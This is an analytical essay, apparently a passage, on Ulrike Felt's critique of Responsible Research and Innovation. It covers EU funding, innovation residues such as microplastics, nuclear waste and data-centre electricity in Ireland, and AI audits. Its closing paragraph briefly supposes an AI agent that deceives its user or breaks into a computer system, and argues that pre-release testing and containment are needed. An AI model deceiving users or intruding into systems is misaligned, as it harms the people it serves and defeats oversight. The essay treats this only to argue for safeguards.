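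Experienced project leaders could belong to 15 or more projects at once, and between 2004 and 2012 the publication points of Norwegian institutions rose by 82% while staff numbers rose by 5%. The Norwegian study concluded that RRI had added one more demand on individual project leaders without changing the system around them. This conclusion agrees with Felt's critique, but the study's author had worked with her concepts and had led the RRI group at the biotechnology centre, so the study is not entirely independent evidence.

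### Rival explanations

Vague policy clearly caused some of the harm, since people cannot carry out an idea they have never heard of or do not understand. But Delgado and Åm argue that vagueness can also be useful. From 2011 to 2013, Delgado worked with a synthetic biology laboratory in Valencia without a fixed task. She and its leader became interested in what biologists mean by "design" and wrote a paper together questioning the assumptions behind the word. A checklist would probably not have led them to this shared question, but they also had time to find it, which a scientist facing a proposal deadline does not. How much harm a vague policy does may therefore depend on the working conditions that Felt describes.

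Weak enforcement also explains a good deal. Most of the EPSRC money for projects that mentioned responsible innovation went to three areas in which the funder had required or strongly encouraged it, so researchers respond when asked. Evidence from Norway suggests that they may do no more than write a paragraph about it. Tabarés and colleagues propose making RRI an evaluation criterion, backed by guidance, support and monitoring, and they accept that this could encourage box-ticking. They could fairly reply to the Norwegian evidence that a rule about proposals is weak enforcement if nobody checks what happens afterwards.

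None of these studies can settle the dispute, because none compared researchers who faced the same RRI rule under different contracts or systems of evaluation. What universities reward helps explain why researchers who would like to do more RRI often do not. It explains less about researchers who think society's concerns have no place in basic research, and the Vienna interviews and the European Research Council suggest there are many such researchers.

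### After Horizon 2020

RRI lost its special status when Horizon Europe began in 2021. The Commission had already broken up its science and society unit in 2019, and it merged that unit's programme with the one for countries that receive less EU research money. Tabarés and colleagues found this troubling, since most researchers still did not know what RRI was. They saw some hope in Horizon Europe's "missions", large programmes organised around societal problems, which give citizens several active roles.

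Doezema and Frahm (2023) write in *The new spirit of technoscience* that Horizon Europe still emphasises ethics, gender, open science, citizen science and science communication. They suggest that RRI became dispensable partly because policy makers had absorbed its message that society should help to steer innovation. They draw on the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello, who argued that capitalism survives by absorbing criticism. On this view, public participation can make innovation look more legitimate without anyone asking whether innovation should be the main route to a better life. They offer this as an interpretation and did not set out to prove it. If they are right, RRI could fail in Felt's sense even where researchers adopt it.

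In July 2025 the Commission proposed a new Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034, with a budget of €175 billion and close links to a new European Competitiveness Fund, subject to negotiation with the European Parliament and the member states. The proposal tied research funding more closely to competitiveness, which in Felt's view had already outweighed the other goals. Responsibility could still have a place in the programme, but Horizon 2020 showed that a mention in the strategy is poor evidence of that. The criteria for choosing projects will be better evidence.

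## From anticipation to long-term care, and the case of AI, 2023–2026

Even if the plant biologist had time to talk to farmers and change her plan, nobody would be required to find out, thirty years later, what the new wheat had done to soils and small farms. Since 2023 Felt has argued that RRI concentrates on how innovations begin and pays little attention to what they leave behind.

In January of that year she began Innovation Residues (INNORES), a five-year project with a €2.5 million grant from the European Research Council. According to the University of Vienna's *Innovation Residues*, residues are the things innovations leave behind that shape people's lives long after the product is made or used. They also outlast the period people consider when deciding whether an innovation is worth having. The project studies nuclear waste, microplastics and data waste in three European countries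 and at EU level.

Felt, Regen and colleagues widened the term "residues" for a 2026 conference panel. Besides material residues such as radioactive waste, the term covers infrastructure that has lost its purpose, such as derelict power plants and closed data centres. It also covers "epistemic" residues, meaning habits of thought that persist although they cause trouble, such as the belief that every problem has a technical solution. Including epistemic residues makes the concept less precise, since almost any idea Felt and her colleagues disagree with could count as one. Material residues are easier to trace, and most of the argument depends on them.

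### What RRI overlooks

Felt, Regen and Ortega (2024), in *How to engage with invisible left-behinds of innovations*, called RRI's effort to align new technologies with society's values "a valuable starting point" that misses an important dimension. In a seminar at TIK, an innovation research centre at the University of Oslo, Felt extended the criticism to co-creation, which her own group had practised in Smart4Health. The main statement of her critique is the essay *Residues that matter* (2025), which faults responsible innovation frameworks for focusing on "one-time, early-stage, and input-centric interventions". The biologist's workshop with farmers would fit this description even if she had held it in month 3, because it would have happened once, before the wheat existed, and would have concerned what went into the design rather than what came out of it.

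Felt proposes "reading innovation in reverse", which means starting with the residue and working back to the choices that produced it. For plastics, this could mean tracing a particle in a field to a tyre or a fleece jacket, then to the decisions that made such products cheap and common, and only then considering the promises made when plastics were new. Felt also writes of the "collateral futures" that residues create, a phrase she had used in German in 2013. By analogy with collateral damage, these are futures that people bring about while pursuing a different one. For example, the people who built nuclear power plants also left later generations with sites to guard for centuries, though that was not their aim.

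Anticipation means considering such futures while people can still change the design. Care, as Felt uses the word, is work that somebody has to keep doing afterwards, such as monitoring a waste store or paying for its repair. Felt and her colleagues want citizens to help decide how this work should be done. In the project's discussions, people consider past choices and who should now be responsible for the results.

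Felt's criticism is too harsh on RRI's theory. Responsiveness, as she herself had explained it in Barcelona, already covered maintenance and later needs, and Stilgoe and Guston opened their handbook chapter *Responsible research and innovation* under the heading "Caring for the future". The criticism fits RRI's practice much better, because the Commission's keys left out responsiveness and short projects end too soon to provide thirty years of care.

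Felt's essay also considers why governments seldom stop to examine what past innovations have left behind. They present innovation as a matter of survival, justified by competitiveness, sovereignty (not depending on foreign suppliers) and resilience, which makes such a pause look reckless. This language has spread well beyond economics ministries. The European Environment Agency introduces its account of the green and digital transitions with the need to "secure competitiveness, resilience and strategic autonomy", although it also warns that digitalisation creates new environmental pressures. A government may have good reasons to worry about foreign suppliers, but Felt's point is strongest where officials treat that worry as enough to justify innovation, without asking which innovations would help.

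### Plastics and nuclear waste

The two older cases show what Felt means, though they went wrong in different ways. Plastics spread from the 1950s, and in 1972 Carpenter and Smith reported in *Science* finding plastic on the surface of the Sargasso Sea. The finding changed little for decades because the industry was growing and its products were useful. In a 2025 interview with Hanna Gabriel for the University of Vienna, Felt said that people had not thought carefully about how a throwaway culture would develop. The issue attracted wide attention only once a possible risk to health and the environment became evident, and by then nobody had a way to remove the particles.

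Austria's decision in 2024 to ban the use of sewage sludge as fertiliser and have it burned illustrates how awkward a late response can be. It came more than fifty years after the Sargasso Sea report, and it meant giving up a source of valuable nutrients while factories went on making plastic. Sewage works remove microplastics, drug residues and heavy metals from wastewater, but these collect in the sludge, so farmers who used it were putting the pollutants back into the soil. Researchers working with Felt on the case presented it in Felt and colleagues' panel. They found that supporters justified the ban largely by microplastics, although the evidence of harm was less clear for these than for many other substances in sludge.

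People knew about nuclear waste from the start, but, as Felt told Gabriel, the industry promised to find a technical solution when the time came. It also gave too little thought to dismantling the plants after 30 or 40 years. Low- and intermediate-level waste needs about 300 years of environmental monitoring, and high-level waste needs systems that last more than 100,000 years. Nobody had electric light 300 years ago, so the people monitoring today's waste in the last decades of that period may live in a society we would not recognise. Felt remarked that we imagine the future with our own habits in it, so we picture these people having picnics or building motorways on top of the waste.

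Felt had seen a shorter-term version in Japan, which she visited with an International Atomic Energy Agency delegation after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Workers had put about 14 million cubic metres of contaminated soil into huge plastic bags. By 2025 the country had still not found a final repository for it.

Closer attention in the 1970s might have helped with plastics. It would have helped less with nuclear waste, because the people in charge already knew about the problem and were allowed to postpone dealing with it. They needed to be obliged to act, for example by a rule that no plant could open until its owner had a plan and the money to dismantle it.

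### Can assessment continue while an innovation spreads?

The difficulty with reading innovation in reverse is that a residue becomes visible once a lot of it has accumulated, and by then people have built factories, jobs and habits around the innovation. This is the dilemma of control, which was one of the reasons for intervening early. If Felt draws attention away from the beginning, she risks giving up the period in which change is easy.

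Her answer is for scientists and decision-makers to keep assessing an innovation as it emerges and expands, and to look for residues before they build up. She told Gabriel that a good science fiction writer should have predicted the traffic jam rather than the car. Someone who counted cars every year would have had a fair chance of seeing the traffic jam coming, and a city could still have built tramlines before everyone moved to the suburbs. So her answer works to some extent, at least for measurable residues that build up gradually.

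However, continuous assessment does not tell decision-makers what to do with the measurements. An official reading the Sargasso Sea report in 1972 would have learned that there was plastic in the ocean, but nobody knew whether it did any harm. She could have restricted packaging, paid for more research or waited, and continuous assessment is compatible with all three. To choose, she would have needed to decide how much evidence justifies a restriction, whether the manufacturer or the public has to provide it, and how much today's shoppers should give up for people who are not yet born. Felt raises this last question when she speaks of justice between generations, and she told Gabriel that she is not against innovation as such. But the advice to weigh long-term consequences does not determine which option the official should choose.

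Slowing down also causes harm. The Soft Machines blog post *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* describes the view that rich countries' economies have grown poorly since the 2008 financial crisis because innovation has slowed. On that view, a medicine that arrives ten years late also leaves behind the deaths of people who were waiting for it. These deaths are even harder to see than microplastics, and a method that starts from physical leftovers will tend to miss them.

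A workable rule would probably have to settle some of this in advance. A government could let a permit expire unless the owner shows how much waste has built up, or set a level of waste at which expansion must stop until someone finds a remedy. Such rules would be crude, and companies would lobby over the numbers, but they would have forced a decision in the 1970s, when a report did not.

### Felt on AI and data waste

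In the Vienna interview, Felt described AI as the next major innovation that is already leaving residues. She distinguished "data producing waste" from "data as waste". The first refers to the energy, water and rare earth materials that companies use up to produce data, keep them available and feed them into AI. The second refers to unused, outdated or irrelevant data that are still stored on servers, such as nine near-identical photographs of the same dinner. *Responsible Data Stewardship* (Utz, 2025) describes a similar "digital waste problem" in generative AI and calls for an ethical framework that covers a system's whole life cycle.

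It is difficult to say which data are waste. A hospital record from 2005 may look useless until a researcher needs it to study a disease that takes twenty years to develop. In 2018, Felt and her co-authors defended diverse university research on much the same grounds. The waste from producing data is a clearer problem, and it has caused a political dispute in Ireland.

Felt told Gabriel that data centres used 20% of Ireland's electricity. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported in July 2026 that they used 23% of metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, and accounted for about three quarters of the growth in the country's consumption over that decade. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store email and films, and do not separate out the electricity used for AI. The residues are the carbon dioxide from generating the electricity and the discarded servers,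 rather than the electricity itself.

Critics of the industry emphasise its emissions. Daly (2024), an energy researcher at University College Cork whose study Friends of the Earth published, calculated that data centres had absorbed all the wind energy Ireland added between 2017 and 2023. The new turbines therefore met new demand and did not reduce existing fossil fuel use. This does not help Ireland meet its own climate targets, although a defender could argue, perhaps rightly, that Europeans would otherwise have used the same services from data centres in another country.

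Felt was struck that people now mention nuclear power as a solution, although Irish law bans it. If Ireland built reactors for its data centres, it would produce nuclear waste for the sake of digital innovation. A researcher on her project is studying how promoters of small reactors present them in Ireland and Austria, including how they treat old waste as an inherited problem and new waste as a manageable one.

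Ireland also tests continuous assessment. Its statisticians have quarterly figures going back to 2015, and the strain on the grid led to an effective moratorium on new connections. Then the government decided it wanted the sector to grow. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new data centres to connect again, with a condition that applies only after six years. Three environmental groups challenged the decision in the High Court in March 2026, as The Irish Times (2026) reported. The Irish Times' *Data centre expansion policy prolongs reliance on fossil fuels* (2026) argues that the new policy builds gas into the industry's growth. Irish officials knew what was happening, responded to it, and then reversed course. This supports what Felt writes about competitiveness, but it suggests that her remedy is too weak on its own. The same pressure exists at EU level. AlgorithmWatch's *What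 Ireland's Data Center Crisis Means for the EU's AI Sovereignty Plans* reports that the EU is moving to triple its data centre capacity.

Felt would like people to ask "Where do we really need AI?" before they introduce it everywhere. The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli (2025) suggests one possible answer in *Environmental Intelligence*. She objects to the long tradition of seeing AI as a way to mechanise human ingenuity and escape the limits of nature. She would have people develop algorithms and digital technology to sustain and enhance life on the planet, and thinks this could steer computing towards responsible, sustainable uses in the public interest. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the article with 13 commentaries, according to an announcement by Suchith Anand (2025), and Felt wrote one of them.

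Leonelli's approach works best when a system has one purpose, such as forecasting floods. A general-purpose model may help forecast floods and also write advertisements, and both uses depend on the same chips and data centre. The model's developer therefore cannot easily say whether "we" need it.

### An audit and a delay

"Responsible AI" is a loose name for the tests, rules and promises that companies and governments use to try to keep AI safe and fair. Felt's remarks on AI concern its resources and data, so she does not herself apply her wider critique to these measures.

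In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the law that month in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit is accountability in Felt's sense, since an outsider checks whether a company has met a set standard. A company could pass every year without anyone asking whether its next model is needed. Staff may also learn to write the documents that auditors like to see, as with the RRI paragraphs in Norway.

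The case for audits is still strong. They recur, so they avoid the "one-time" part of Felt's objection to RRI. They do not depend on a company's good intentions, which may change when a rival releases something better. Because the law covers all large developers, a careful one loses less by complying. Competition could still weaken the audits if developers choose and pay their own auditors, because a strict auditor might lose clients. It could also lead companies to lobby for an easier standard. But legislators can deal with both problems, and the studies of Horizon 2020 and the EPSRC suggest that voluntary responsibility without enforcement reaches few people.

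Suppose instead that an AI company delays training its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). No accident or form has forced it to. The company has made time to deal with a concern, which is close to what Felt asks of universities. On her distinction, the delay looks more like response-ability than the audit does.

But the company has also chosen the concern, the length of the delay and what counts as improvement. Response-ability also means answering other people's questions, and some of them might ask about electricity, jobs or whether to train the model at all. Without an outside check, the public could not tell how well the company had used the six weeks. Competition also discourages such delays, because rivals can keep training, and a company that falls behind may not feel able to delay again.

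If only one of the two could be kept, the audit would be the better choice, despite being more bureaucratic, because a company can end a self-imposed delay whenever it likes. Auditors could make delays more useful by checking what a company found during one and whether it changed its plans as a result. That would be closer to what Felt wants than a check on paperwork, and it would let a cautious company show what it gained from the lost weeks.

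Her critique has much less to offer on harm from a model's own behaviour, because the cases it draws on, such as nuclear waste and microplastics, don't pursue goals. An AI agent that deceives its user or breaks into a computer system can do its damage in minutes, and care for what is left comes too late for the victim. To prevent this, developers have to test and contain a model before release, and sometimes during training. Felt thinks RRI relies too heavily on such early interventions, but for this danger they matter most.
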